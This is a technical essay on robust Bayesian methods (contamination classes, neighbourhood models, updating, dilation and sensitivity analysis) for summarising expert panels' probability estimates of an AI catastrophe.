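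In the 1970s, the mathematician Glenn Shafer proposed a form of discounting that gives each expert the same interval as a contamination class does. His theory uses belief functions, which can assign weight to a set of outcomes without dividing it among them. If an expert says 10% and the analyst considers that expert 90% reliable, the analyst assigns a weight of 0.09 to catastrophe, 0.81 to no catastrophe and the remaining 0.10 to "one or the other". The belief in catastrophe is the weight that definitely supports it, 9%. Its plausibility is all the weight that doesn't rule it out, 9% + 10% = 19%. Caprio and colleagues note that a belief function is the lower probability of a credal set, and the improb software implements the contamination class as a belief function for the same reason.

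Shafer's theory differs in how it combines the experts after discounting them. Its standard method, Dempster's rule, multiplies their weights together, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. In the example panel, 18 experts consider catastrophe less likely than not, and the rule treats each of their answers as independent evidence against it. With every expert discounted by ε = 0.1, the combined probability is below one in 100 billion, far lower than any answer except the 0%. Experts who have read the same papers don't supply 20 independent pieces of evidence, so the rule is unsuitable for a panel like this.

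Averaging the discounted experts works much better. The average of the 20 lower bounds is (1 − ε) times the mean answer, and the average of the 20 upper bounds is that figure plus ε. With ε = 0.1 this gives 16.0% to 26.0%, the same range as the class around the mean. The analyst can also use a different ε for each expert. If ε is 0.9 for the expert at 99% and 0.1 for everyone else, the range becomes 12.1% to 26.1%. The lower bound falls by about four points because that expert's high answer now contributes less to it, while the upper bound hardly changes.

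## Choosing the contamination share and the shape of the class

The contamination class keeps a single outlier from setting the range, but the range then depends heavily on the analyst's choice of ε. This is the main objection to the method, and it is most serious when the central estimate is small. With a central estimate of 1% and ε = 0.1, the class runs from 0.9% to 10.9%, and 10 of the 10.9 percentage points in the upper bound come from ε. For the same panel, the upper bound would be 5.95% with ε = 0.05 and 20.8% with ε = 0.2.

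The bottom hardly moves. In odds, the upper bound of 10.9% is 12 times the central estimate, while the lower bound is smaller than the central estimate by a factor of only 1.1. If an analyst wants the upper bound to stay within a factor k of the central estimate in odds, the largest ε she can use is

(k − 1)/(k + 1/o),

where o is the odds of the central estimate. For a factor of 3, this is 0.17 around a central estimate of 10%, 0.02 around 1% and 0.002 around 0.1%. A value such as 0.1, chosen out of habit, is therefore a moderate allowance for error around 10% and an enormous one around 0.1%.

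An upper bound that consists mostly of ε can be right. If a reader thinks there is a one in ten chance that her central estimate is worthless, and has no idea what to put in its place, then an upper bound of 10.9% follows. But she needs a reason to set ε at 0.1 rather than 0.02.

The contamination share ε is easier to choose if one starts from a decision. Suppose a regulator would act if the upper bound exceeded 5%. With a central estimate of 1%, the bound passes 5% once ε exceeds (0.05 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 0.04. The regulator then only has to judge whether her doubt about the estimate is larger than about 4%, and anyone who disagrees can see what the disagreement is about.

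### Disagreement the class leaves out

The class also fails to summarise the panel's disagreement. With ε = 0.1, nine of the example panel's 20 answers fall below the class's lower bound of 9%. Lowering that bound to 5% would require an ε of 0.5, which would raise the upper bound to 55%, higher than all but two of the answers.

To report the disagreement and also allow for error, an analyst can start from an interval instead of a single number. *Distortions of imprecise probabilities* (Nieto-Barba, Montes and Miranda, 2024) studies ways of widening a whole credal set. In its main example, the analyst lowers each lower probability and raises each upper probability by the same number of percentage points. For the middle half of the example panel, a margin of five points widens the interval from 2%–20% to 0%–25%. Widening the interval directly gives the same bounds for any event as widening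 each distribution in the set and combining the results, though the paper shows that the two procedures can give different bounds on average payoffs. The analyst should still report the trimmed interval next to the widened one, so that readers can tell the disagreement from the added margin.

### Three ways to set ε

Huber's original use of ε suggests setting it to the share of respondents who were careless or misread the question. If two of 20 answers are faulty, ε is 0.1. The formula then fits exactly if the centre is the mean of the sound answers. Suppose the experts at 70% and 99% misread the question. The other 18 answers have a mean of 10.4%, and the class around it runs from 9.4% to 19.4%. These are the lowest and highest means the panel could have after the two experts correct their answers.

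An analyst who knows which answers are faulty can ask those experts again. If she doesn't know, and uses the median as the centre, the share of faulty answers is the wrong number to put into the formula. Correcting two unidentified faulty answers in the example panel could lower the median to 5% but couldn't raise it above 10%. The class runs from 9% to 19%, so it leaves out most of the values the median could take and includes many that are too high.

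The share is also hard to estimate. Suppose the analyst of a large survey asks 20 randomly chosen respondents again and finds two mistakes. The 95% confidence interval for the share of mistakes in the whole survey is about 1% to 32%. With a central estimate of 10%, the top of the class ranges from 11% to 39% across that interval.

**Trust in the centre.** A reader can instead treat ε as the probability that the central estimate is worthless. The best guide would be how often the medians of similar panels have been badly wrong, but nobody has such a record for unprecedented catastrophes. She also has to decide what she would believe if the estimate were worthless. The upper bound of the unrestricted class assumes that catastrophe would then be certain, which few readers would accept. If she would go no higher than 50%, the upper bound for a central estimate of 10% and ε = 0.1 is 0.9 × 10%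 + 0.1 × 50% = 14%, instead of 19%. Lowering this maximum from 100% to 50% reduces the upper bound about as much as halving ε, so she should justify both choices with equal care.

She can check her ε by naming the lowest and highest probabilities she takes seriously. Suppose these are 5% and 25%, and her central estimate is 10%. The upper figure requires ε = (25 − 10)/(100 − 10) = 0.17, and the lower one requires ε = 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. No single ε gives both, so the contamination class has the wrong shape for her opinion.

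**Matching a trimmed interval.** Choosing ε to reproduce a trimmed interval still requires a judgement, because the analyst has to choose the trim share instead. It also works poorly for the example panel, where dropping two answers at each end leaves an interval of 0.5% to 40%. With the class centred on the median, an ε of 0.33 matches the top but puts the bottom at 6.7%, while the 0.95 needed to match the bottom puts the top at 95.5%. A contamination class can match both ends only if its centre is 0.8%, which is too low to represent this panel. If the analyst matches only the top, the upper bound is simply the trimmed bound.

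Of the three, only trust in the centre fits the purpose of the class. It is also the least objective, so the analyst should explain why she chose her ε and not present it as a measurement.

### What robust Bayesian statisticians advise

Berger and Berliner define ε as the amount of error in the central distribution that the analyst thinks possible, but this definition doesn't give her a number. In *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996) argue that people are usually less sure of the tails of a distribution, where the extreme values are, than of its body. As a reasonable starting point, they recommend an ε of 0.1 in the body, increasing to 0.4 in the tails. They don't test these figures against any record of past errors.

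The advice doesn't carry over directly to the probability of a single yes-or-no event. Moreno and colleagues prove that ε can differ only between regions whose total probabilities the analyst has fixed. If the analyst allows every contamination, ε must be the same everywhere. A yes-or-no event has only two regions, so fixing their probabilities would leave nothing uncertain. Using the tail figure anyway, because catastrophe is an extreme outcome, would give a range of 0.6% to 40.6% around a central estimate of 1%.

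Other statisticians focus on the class as a whole. Bose, in *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*, considers classes built from mixtures of simple distributions and says that the main difficulty is turning what people know into a suitable class. Kadane, Moreno and colleagues, in *Applying Non-parametric Robust Bayesian Analysis to Non-Opinionated Judicial Neutrality*, look for priors that could represent a neutral judge in an age discrimination case. They seek large classes whose bounds still depend on the data, and use them to find which assumptions matter most. An analyst of expert opinion can borrow this approach by gradually widening the class and noting when the range stops being informative. The range stops being informative at a much smaller ε when the central estimate is 1% than when it is 10%.

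### Other neighbourhoods around the same centre

The contamination class is one kind of neighbourhood, also called a distortion model. An analyst builds a neighbourhood by choosing a central distribution and a way of measuring distance from it, then including every distribution within a chosen distance δ. *A Unifying Frame for Neighbourhood and Distortion Models* (Miranda, Montes and Destercke, 2019) compares the best-known kinds. The table shows the bounds that four of them give for the probability of a single event. If a formula gives less than 0% or more than 100%, the bound is 0% or 100%.

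| Class | Lower bound | Upper bound | Around 10% | Around 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, ε = 0.1 | (1 − ε)p₀ | (1 − ε)p₀ + ε | 9% to 19% | 0.9% to 10.9% |
| Total variation, δ = 0.05 | p₀ − δ | p₀ + δ | 5% to 15% | 0% to 6% |
| Pari-mutuel, δ = 0.5 | (1 + δ)p₀ − δ | (1 + δ)p₀ | 0% to 15% | 0% to 1.5% |
| Odds factor, k = 3 | p₀/(p₀ + k(1 − p₀)) | kp₀/(kp₀ + 1 − p₀) | 3.6% to 25% | 0.34% to 2.9% |

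The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For a single event, the class therefore adds and subtracts a fixed margin, δ. This is easy to explain, but a margin of five percentage points is moderate around 10% and far too coarse around 1%, where the range runs from 0% to 6% and most of the upper bound comes from δ.

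The pari-mutuel class comes from horse racing, where δ is the house's cut (Montes, Miranda and Destercke, 2017, *A study of the Pari-Mutuel Model*). If a ticket pays one euro when an event with a 10% probability happens, its fair price is 10 cents. With δ = 0.5, the bookmaker adds half and charges 15 cents, so the event's upper probability is 15%. A ticket against the event has a fair price of 90 cents. Adding half would make it 1.35 euros, but nobody would pay more than the one euro it could return, so the upper probability of "no event" is 100% and the lower probability of the event is 0%.

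The pari-mutuel class keeps the upper bound proportional to a small central estimate, while the contamination class doesn't. However, with δ = 0.5 its lower bound is 0% for every central estimate up to one third. For a central estimate of 10%, the lower bound is above 0% only if δ is below about 0.11, and the upper bound then can't exceed 11.1%. The class therefore suits a reader who cares only about the upper bound, or who thinks the risk might be zero.

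An odds factor works better for small probabilities when both bounds matter. If the centre is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, dividing the odds by 3 gives 1 to 27, or 3.6%, and multiplying them by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 25%. Both bounds differ from the centre by the same factor in odds, so it takes equally strong evidence to move from the centre to either one, even though the interval is lopsided in percentage points. The reader can therefore choose k by asking how strong a piece of evidence the panel might have missed or misjudged.

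The odds factor also fits the example panel better. A factor of 6 gives a range of 1.8% to 40%, fairly close to the trimmed interval of 0.5% to 40%, whereas a contamination class with the same upper bound has a lower bound of 6.7%.

But an odds factor can give too narrow a range around a small central estimate. A factor of 3 around 0.1%, the median sceptic's starting estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, gives a range of 0.03% to 0.3%. A range that included the concerned group's median of 25% would require a factor of more than 300. A reader who thinks a small estimate might rest on a basic mistake needs either a very large k or a contamination class with an ε she can defend.

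#### What the formal comparison adds

Miranda and colleagues compare the neighbourhoods by size for the same δ, by number of extreme points, and by the mathematical properties of their bounds and distance measures. Sizes are hard to compare because δ has a different meaning in each class. It can be a share of contaminated data, a bookmaker's fee or a distance. In their odds formula, the factor k is 1/(1 − δ), so k = 3 corresponds to δ = 2/3. With δ = 0.1 in every class and a central estimate of 10%, the odds class runs from 9.1% to 11.0%, pari-mutuel from 1% to 11%, contamination from 9% to 19%, and total variation from 0% to 20%. Using the same δ in a different class could therefore change the width of the range tenfold.

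With more than two outcomes, the odds class has two versions. One limits how far the odds of each event can move. *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions* (Miranda, 2025) describes the other, which limits the ratio between the probabilities of every pair of events. The two versions are identical for a single yes-or-no event. Miranda and colleagues find that the pairwise version is the most precise of the classes for a given δ but has the worst mathematical properties. For instance, its bounds on events don't always determine its bounds on average payoffs.

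They conclude that contamination seems to be the best model overall, though this depends on which property the user needs. One reason is that it has few extreme points. For a question with five outcomes, like the AI Impacts question on the long-run effect of AI, contamination has five. By their formulas, the maximum is 30 for pari-mutuel, 60 for total variation, and 30 and 120 for the two odds versions. *Unifying neighbourhood and distortion models* (2020), a longer comparison by the same three researchers, uses similar criteria. These advantages matter for calculations with many outcomes, but for a single event every class is an interval with two ends, so an analyst reporting one small probability has little reason to prefer contamination on these grounds.

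*Neighbourhood Models Induced by the Euclidean Distance and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Montes, 2023) adds two more neighbourhoods. For one yes-or-no event, the Euclidean neighbourhood is the total variation neighbourhood with a rescaled δ. The other uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With δ = 0.1 around a central estimate of 10%, the Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood runs from about 0.09% to 25.7%. Its upper bound is close to that of an odds factor of 3, but its lower bound is almost 40 times lower. Two analysts could agree on the centre and nearly agree on the upper bound, yet give a regulator very different lower bounds.

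A more flexible class can match any pair of bounds on either side of the centre. Pelessoni and Vicig point out in *Conditioning and Dilation with Coherent Nearly-Linear Models* that it includes the contamination, total variation and pari-mutuel models as special cases. Its lower probability is bp₀ + a, or zero if that is negative. The reader who wanted 5% to 25% around 10% can get it with b = 0.875 and a = −0.0375. For one event, this only returns the two numbers she started with, but the class becomes useful when she wants to apply the same attitude to other events.

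### Limits on the contamination

An analyst can also narrow a contamination class by ruling out some contaminations. This helps most when she has different reasons for doubt and can say more about some than about others. Bose (1994), in *Bayesian robustness with more than one class of contaminations*, deals with prior information of this kind, which is more precise in some respects than in others. With two sources of error, the class has the form

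π = (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)π₀ + ε₁q₁ + ε₂q₂,

where q₁ and q₂ come from different allowed sets.

Suppose a reader gives 83% of the weight to the example panel's median of 10%. She gives 15% to the possibility that the median is somewhat off, and for that share she allows any probability within the panel's middle half, from 2% to 20%. She gives the last 2% to the possibility that the whole field is mistaken, and for that share she allows any probability from 0% to 100%. The lower bound is 8.3% + 0.15 × 2% = 8.6%, and the upper bound is 8.3% + 0.15 × 20% + 2% = 13.3%. If she allowed any probability for the full 17%, the range would run from 8.3% to 25.3%.

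Taking the first limit from a trimmed interval gives single respondents little influence. If one expert moves the top of the middle half from 20% to 25%, the upper bound rises by 0.75 percentage points. The small-probability problem is less severe but remains. With a central estimate of 1% and a first source limited to between 0.1% and 5%, the upper bound is 3.6%, and two of those percentage points come from ε₂.

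Another kind of limit, called a quantile constraint, fixes the probability that q gives to certain regions. Suppose the central distribution gives catastrophe a 10% probability before 2100, including 2% before 2050. With ε = 0.1 and no limit on q, the probability of catastrophe before 2050 ranges from 1.8% to 11.8%. If q must also put exactly 10% before 2100, the contamination can add at most 0.1 × 10%, or one percentage point, to the probability before 2050, so the range narrows to 1.8% to 2.8%.

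The constraint removes most of the imprecision about the earlier date, but it fixes the probability of catastrophe before 2100 at 10%. It makes sense only for someone who trusts the total probability but doubts the timing, and in expert surveys people usually doubt the total most. A weaker limit is easier to defend. If q can assign any probability from 5% to 20% to catastrophe before 2100, the resulting probability of catastrophe ranges from 9.5% to 11% before 2100 and from 1.8% to 3.8% before 2050.

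When the regional totals are fixed, ε can vary between regions, as Moreno and colleagues propose. An analyst who is especially unsure when a catastrophe would happen could use ε = 0.4 for the period before 2100. The probability of catastrophe before 2050 would then range from 0.6 × 2% = 1.2% to 1.2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%.

Their example shows how to decide which constraint to add next. They consider an unknown quantity with a quarter of its probability below −0.954, half between −0.954 and 0.954, and a quarter above. After one noisy measurement of 0, they ask how likely the quantity is to be negative. With ε = 0.2 everywhere, the answer's range is 21 percentage points wide. Allowing error only in the middle region reduces the range to 17 points, while allowing it only in one tail reduces it to 3. They therefore add a constraint in the middle, fixing the probability between −0.954 and 0 at a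 quarter, and the range shrinks to 8.7 points. When the measurement is 1 instead of 0, the range is 14 points wide, and no number of extra constraints in the tails narrows it.

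## Recomputing the bounds when evidence arrives

A serious accident or a breakthrough in safety research may come long before the next survey, and readers will want to know how it changes the published range. If the range represents a credal set, the analyst applies Bayes' theorem to every member of the set and takes the lowest and highest results as the new bounds.

To update a probability with Bayes' theorem, the analyst multiplies its odds by the likelihood ratio. Suppose an accident is five times as probable if the catastrophe will happen as if it won't, so the ratio is 5. A probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 5 to 9, or 35.7%. If the same ratio applies to every probability in the set, updating doesn't change their order, so the analyst only has to update the lowest and the highest.

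The table shows the example panel's ranges after either evidence with a ratio of 5 or reassuring evidence with a ratio of 1/5. The trimmed interval drops the two lowest and two highest answers. The contamination class is centred on the median, with ε = 0.1 and no limit on the contamination.

| Range | Before | After a ratio of 5 | After a ratio of 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous range | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
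| Raw range | 0% to 99% | 0% to 99.8% | 0% to 95.2% |
| Trimmed interval | 0.5% to 40% | 2.5% to 76.9% | 0.1% to 11.8% |
| Contamination class | 9% to 19% | 33.1% to 54.0% | 1.9% to 4.5% |

The contamination class doubles in width after the alarming evidence and shrinks to less than three percentage points after the reassuring evidence. In odds, though, its upper bound is 2.4 times its lower bound in all three columns, and the trimmed interval's upper bound stays about 133 times its lower bound. Evidence that everyone reads the same way moves the range up or down without reducing the disagreement, even if the new range looks narrower in percentages.

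Reassuring evidence can even increase an outlier's influence in percentage points. After an update with a likelihood ratio of 1/5, leaving out the expert at 99% lowers the top of the raw range by 63 points, from 95.2% to 31.8%, compared with 29 points before the evidence. Trimming before or after updating gives the same interval, because updating doesn't change the order of the answers.

### Answers that no evidence can move

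With a likelihood ratio of L, a probability p becomes

pL / (pL + 1 − p).

If p is 0, the result is 0 for any finite L, and if p is 1, the result is 1 for any L above zero. Someone who answers 0% or 100% is therefore committed to ignoring all evidence short of proof. If one expert answers 0% and another answers 100%, no such evidence can change the published range. With one more respondent at 100%, the example panel's range would be 0% to 100% both before an accident and after ten, although its median would have risen.

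Removing only the exact 0 and 1 from a vacuous set doesn't help if the set still includes every probability in between. Updating moves every member, but the set as a whole stays the same, because for any probability between 0 and 1, however close to either end, some member started at the value that updates to it.

Proof is different because it has zero probability under one of the two possibilities. Reaching 2100 safely, for example, would prove that no catastrophe happened before then. Every member below 100% would then move to 0%. For a member at exactly 100%, Bayes' theorem would require dividing zero by zero, so she would have no updated probability.

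In the example panel's raw range, only the bottom, at 0%, cannot change. The top can fall, but lowering it from 99% to 50% takes evidence that is 99 times as probable if there will be no catastrophe as if there will be one. If a floor of 0.01% replaced the zero, evidence five times as probable if there will be a catastrophe would raise the bottom to about 0.05%.

If no answers are dogmatic, enough shared evidence brings people's probabilities closer together. After four independent pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 each, the trimmed interval of 0.5% to 40% becomes 75.8% to 99.8%. Stewart and Nielsen's *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* describes the general result, that differences in priors "wash out" in the limit under a few conditions, as a pillar of Bayesian philosophy. It also repeats a warning that the short run often matters more. The short run does matter more for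 an unprecedented catastrophe, because a long series of informative observations may never arrive in time.

### The bounds for a whole class

For a yes-or-no event, updating the two ends of a contamination class is enough to find the new bounds. But an event such as catastrophe can cover many narrower hypotheses, each with its own likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The updated, or posterior, bounds then depend on which hypotheses get the contamination.

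Let m₀ be the probability of the evidence under the central distribution, and P₀ the posterior probability of the event under that distribution. Let s be the highest likelihood of any hypothesis inside the event and t the highest of any outside it. If the contamination can be any distribution, the bounds are

upper = [(1 − ε)m₀P₀ + εs] / [(1 − ε)m₀ + εs]

lower = (1 − ε)m₀P₀ / [(1 − ε)m₀ + εt].

Each denominator is the total probability of the evidence under the mixture, and each numerator is the part that comes from hypotheses inside the event. The posterior is highest when the contamination is on whichever hypothesis inside the event best predicted the evidence, and lowest when it is on whichever hypothesis outside the event best predicted it.

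The formulas reproduce the range in the table. Suppose the accident has a probability of 50% if catastrophe will happen and 10% if it won't. With a central estimate of 10%, m₀ is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14, and P₀ is 0.05/0.14 = 35.7%. With ε = 0.1, the bounds are

upper = (0.045 + 0.05) / (0.126 + 0.05) = 54.0%

lower = 0.045 / (0.126 + 0.01) = 33.1%.

Sivaganesan's *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval* (1993) credits Huber with first considering this range of posterior probabilities for arbitrary contaminations in 1973. Berger and Berliner also studied the range.

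A quicker method is to update only the median and build a new class around it, but this gives different bounds. After a likelihood ratio of 5, the new class runs from 32.1% to 42.1%. After a ratio of 1/5, it runs from 2.0% to 12.0%, whereas updating the original class gives 1.9% to 4.5%. The original class represents doubt about the median before the evidence, and reassuring evidence counts against the contamination as well as the median. A new class adds another 10% of doubt about the result. That makes sense if the reader also doubts the likelihood ratio, but then she should say so, because using a new class nearly triples the upper bound when the ratio is 1/5.

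### When one hypothesis fits too well

The upper bound can rise sharply if the analyst divides catastrophe into many scenarios, even when the evidence is no stronger overall. Suppose there are 100 scenarios, each with a probability of 0.1% in the central distribution, for a total of 10%. An accident then happens in an unusual way that had a probability of 40.1% under one scenario, and 0.1% under each of the other 99 and under no catastrophe. Its average probability across the catastrophe scenarios is 0.5%, so the likelihood ratio is still 5 and the central estimate still rises to 35.7%.

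With ε = 0.1, however, the upper bound is now

(0.00045 + 0.0401) / (0.00126 + 0.0401) = 98.0%,

instead of 54.0%. It comes from a prior that puts all of the contamination on the one scenario that turned out to fit. That scenario's prior probability is 10.09%, about 100 times what the central distribution gives it. Nobody would have singled it out before the accident. The lower bound stays at 33.1%, because no hypothesis outside catastrophe predicted the accident particularly well.

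Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, trace extreme sensitivity of this kind to the order of the calculation. The analyst finds the worst prior after seeing the data, so it can differ for every possible observation. More detailed evidence makes it easier for some narrow hypothesis to fit far better than the central distribution does. Ruggeri (2018), in lecture slides titled *Bayesian Robustness*, lists the class with all contaminations among the "useless classes" whose ranges are easy to compute. That label is fair for an event divided into 100 scenarios, but too harsh for a single yes-or-no event with agreed likelihoods, because the contamination can't be concentrated on a narrower hypothesis that fits the evidence better.

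*Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) restricts the contamination to distributions with a single peak, both with and without requiring symmetry. Sivaganesan's later paper instead requires the whole mixture to have a single peak, in the same place as the central distribution's. A mixture with a single peak can't have an isolated spike at a distant hypothesis that happens to fit the evidence, because giving that hypothesis extra weight also requires enough weight on everything in between.

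In Sivaganesan's example, the central distribution for an unknown quantity is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. After a measurement of 3 with variance 1, the central distribution puts 95% of its posterior probability between 0.40 and 3.60. With ε = 0.1 and the single-peak requirement, the posterior probability of that interval ranges from 86.1% to 96.3%. The formulas for unrestricted contaminations give about 55% to 97%. For a less surprising measurement of 1, Sivaganesan finds a range of only 94.5% to 95.1% for the corresponding interval, while unrestricted contaminations allow about 86% to 96%.

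The restriction helps less when the evidence is far from what the central distribution predicted. Ruggeri reproduces results by Shyamalkumar for a similar problem, with a central distribution of mean 0 and variance 1 and again ε = 0.1. After a measurement of 4 with normal errors, the posterior mean lies between 1.85 and 4.48 with arbitrary contaminations, and between 1.96 and 3.34 with symmetric single-peaked ones. If the errors instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which makes large errors more common, the second range becomes 0.57 to 1.62, which doesn't overlap with the range for normal errors. The assumption about how the evidence arises therefore matters more here than the contamination of the prior, and surveys of AI risk seldom ask about it.

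Single peaks require hypotheses that lie along a scale, so an analyst could use them for the date of a catastrophe but not for 100 scenarios in no particular order. For those scenarios, she could instead limit the share of the contamination that any one of them receives. Limiting each to a tenth lowers the upper bound from 98.0% to 84.9%. Spreading the contamination evenly over the catastrophe scenarios brings the bound back to 54.0%.

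### Evidence that widens the range either way

Experts may also disagree about what a piece of evidence means. Suppose two experts both put catastrophe at 10% and are asked about a major accident in the next five years. The first thinks an accident would show that AI systems are hard to control, and gives it a probability of 50% if catastrophe is coming and 10% if not. The second thinks an accident would lead governments to regulate in time, and gives it a probability of 10% if catastrophe is coming and 50% if not.

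Both experts start at 10%, so their range is a single point, but in five years it will be wider whether or not the accident happens. If it happens, the first expert moves to 35.7% and the second to 2.2%. If it doesn't, they move to 5.8% and 16.7%.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, use "dilation" to mean that, for every possible outcome of an observation, the new range of probabilities contains the old one and extends beyond it. Their simplest example uses two coin tosses. Each toss has a 50% chance of heads, but nothing is known about how the tosses are connected, so they might always match or always differ. The probability of heads on the second toss is exactly 50% before the first toss, and anywhere from 0% to 100% after it, however the first coin lands.

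The ranges in the table don't dilate, even though some of them get wider. When all members agree on which way the evidence points, both bounds move in the same direction (unless one is stuck at 0% or 100%), so the new range can't extend beyond the old one at both ends. In the example with likelihoods of 50% and 10%, the class of 9% to 19% becomes 33.1% to 54.0% if the accident happens and 5.2% to 11.5% if it doesn't.

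A contamination class can dilate if the analyst also doubts the likelihoods. She then contaminates the joint distribution, which gives a probability to each combination of catastrophe or no catastrophe with accident or no accident. Let d be the central probability that catastrophe and accident both happen, minus the product of their separate probabilities. If the accident is evidence for catastrophe, Wasserman and Seidenfeld's condition for dilation is that ε is larger than both

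d / [p₀(1 − m₀)] and d / [(1 − p₀)m₀].

If the accident has a likelihood of 50% given catastrophe and 10% otherwise, the range widens whether or not the accident happens only when ε is at least 0.42, so a class with ε = 0.1 is safe. With likelihoods of 11% and 10%, that threshold drops to about 0.01. The same class, which starts at 9% to 19%, then widens to 5.2% to 57.6% if the accident happens and 8.8% to 19.8% if it doesn't. This happens because the evidence is so weak that a small contamination can reverse its direction.

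This is awkward for Bayesians, because a well-known argument by Ramsey and Good says that free information is always worth having before a decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld mention that Weichselberger and Pöhlmann noticed dilation in an expert system and suggested not collecting the information that caused it. In a comment published with the paper, Constantinos Goutis objects that dilation only reveals uncertainty that was there from the start. The two experts at 10% illustrate his point. They agreed on the probability of catastrophe but never on how it was related to accidents, and a survey that asked only for the probability of catastrophe missed the disagreement. Ignoring the accident wouldn't remove that disagreement, but a survey team can find it early by asking respondents how probable a few possible developments are if catastrophe is coming, and how probable they are if it isn't.

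Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that, among neighbourhoods of a uniform distribution that treat all outcomes alike, only density ratio classes are immune to dilation. These classes correspond to the pairwise version of the odds factor. A factor of 3 around 10% gives a range of 3.6% to 25%. Evidence with a central likelihood ratio of 5 moves that range to 15.6% to 62.5%, even if the likelihoods are in doubt by the same factor. Updating the median first and then applying the factor gives the same range, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between updating an old class and building a new one.

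## Testing and reporting the range

An analyst who publishes a range has usually chosen how much to trim, how large to make ε, which central estimate to use and what to do with zeros, none of which the experts' answers determine. A sensitivity analysis measures how much the bounds depend on those choices. She starts from one version of the range, changes one choice at a time and records both bounds after each change. Then she changes the choices together.

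All four choices arise in a contamination class around the example panel's median, with the contamination limited to a trimmed interval. The starting version uses ε = 0.1 and a trim share of 10%, so the contamination can range from 0.5% to 40%. It replaces the zero with a floor of 0.01%.

| Choice changed | New setting | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | starting version | 9.1% | 13.0% |
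| Trim share | 0% | 9.0% | 18.9% |
| Trim share | 5% | 9.0% | 16.0% |
| Trim share | 25% | 9.2% | 11.0% |
| ε | 0.05 | 9.5% | 11.5% |
| ε | 0.2 | 8.1% | 16.0% |
| Centre | mean | 16.1% | 20.0% |
| Centre | geometric mean of the odds | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| Floor | 0.1% | 9.1% | 13.0% |

The choice of centre matters most. The floor has no effect here, but only because the median and the trimmed interval both ignore the lowest answer. With the geometric mean of the odds as the centre, the higher floor raises both bounds by about 0.7 percentage points. The effect of ε depends on the trim share. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 adds three percentage points to the upper bound with a 10% trim share, and almost nine without trimming.

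The settings in the table allow 72 combinations. Across all of them, the lower bound runs from 5.4% to 17.0% and the upper bound from 7.4% to 34.1%. Changing a single setting raised the upper bound to 20.0% at most. The analyst can find these limits without computing all 72 combinations. The highest upper bound, for example, comes from the highest centre, no trimming and the largest ε. If the set of allowed contaminations is convex, a class with a smaller ε lies inside the class with a larger one, as Moreno and colleagues point out, so intermediate values of ε can't produce a wider range.

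### Slopes

A slope, the change in a bound for a small change in one choice, gives some of the same information with less work. When the class allows every contamination, the upper bound rises by 1 − p₀ per unit of ε and the lower bound falls by p₀. With a central estimate of 10%, raising ε by 0.01 raises the upper bound by 0.9 percentage points and reduces the lower bound by 0.1 points. If a trimmed interval limits the contamination, the upper bound's slope is the top of that interval minus p₀. In the starting version that is 40% − 10%, so the same increase in ε raises the upper bound by only 0.3 points.

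Slopes can be compared only after each is multiplied by a plausible change in its input. Both bounds have a slope of 0.9 with respect to the centre, so moving the centre 7.8 points, from the median to the mean, raises each bound by 7 points.

Until the analyst updates on evidence, the formulas are linear, so these slopes are exact for steps of any size. After updating, the slopes change with ε. For evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, the unrestricted class's upper bound initially rises at 23 points per 0.1 of ε, but it rises only 18 points from ε = 0 to ε = 0.1 and 12 points over the next 0.1.

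Moreno and colleagues use derivatives, taken after an update, to find which part of a prior contributes most to the width of a range. In one example, they divide an unknown quantity into three regions. After a measurement of 0, the derivative is 0.87 for the middle region and 0.31 for each tail. The middle region also ranks first in the full calculation. They use the derivatives only for comparison, since a value of 0.87 is hard to interpret by itself.

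### Removing respondents until the conclusion changes

People usually publish a range to support a claim, which may depend on very few respondents. A deletion test finds the smallest number of respondents whose removal would change whether the claim is true. In the example panel of 20 experts, removing the three lowest answers (0%, 0.1% and 0.5%) raises the bottom of the raw range to 1%, so three deletions are enough to make it true that every remaining expert puts the risk at 1% or more.

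Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed this kind of test for economics. They look for the small share of a data set whose removal changes a result most, and for the smallest share whose removal changes it by a given amount. Several published results reversed when they dropped less than 1% of the sample. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing one observation out of 16,500 changed whether loans appeared to raise or lower household profit. Other results held when they dropped 5% or even 10%.

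Standard errors don't measure this fragility, because they shrink as the sample grows, while the effect of dropping the most influential 1% of the data generally doesn't. Broderick and colleagues find that a result can be fragile even when the model is correct and there are no gross outliers, if the effect is small compared with the noise. In one study of cash transfers, trimming the outliers didn't reliably reduce the fragility.

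Finding the right people to remove is hard in their setting. With 400 observations, there are more than a billion ways to drop four, and testing them all at one second each would take over 33 years, so they use an approximation. Removing the most influential observation first and then the next can also fail. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five points and a fitted line, where the point that moves the line most when removed alone isn't among the three that move it most when removed together. The paper also presents a fast exact method for regressions of this kind. These methods aren't needed for the end of a range, because removing the lowest answers always raises the minimum most, and sorting finds those answers.

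The AI Impacts survey from December 2024 shows how few people a median can depend on. Of the 1,489 people who answered any version of its extinction question, 51% gave at least 10%, which puts the median at 10%. Allowing for rounding in the 51%, removing somewhere between 15 and 45 of the people who gave at least 10%, or 1% to 3% of all respondents to the question, would bring the median below 10%.

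Removing the most influential respondents will always change the result somewhat, because the analyst picks them for their effect on it. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) provides a test for linear regression of whether the largest influence is greater than chance would produce. The test splits the remaining data into blocks, finds the largest influence in each, and uses these values to estimate how large it normally gets. A panel of 20 is too small to split this way.

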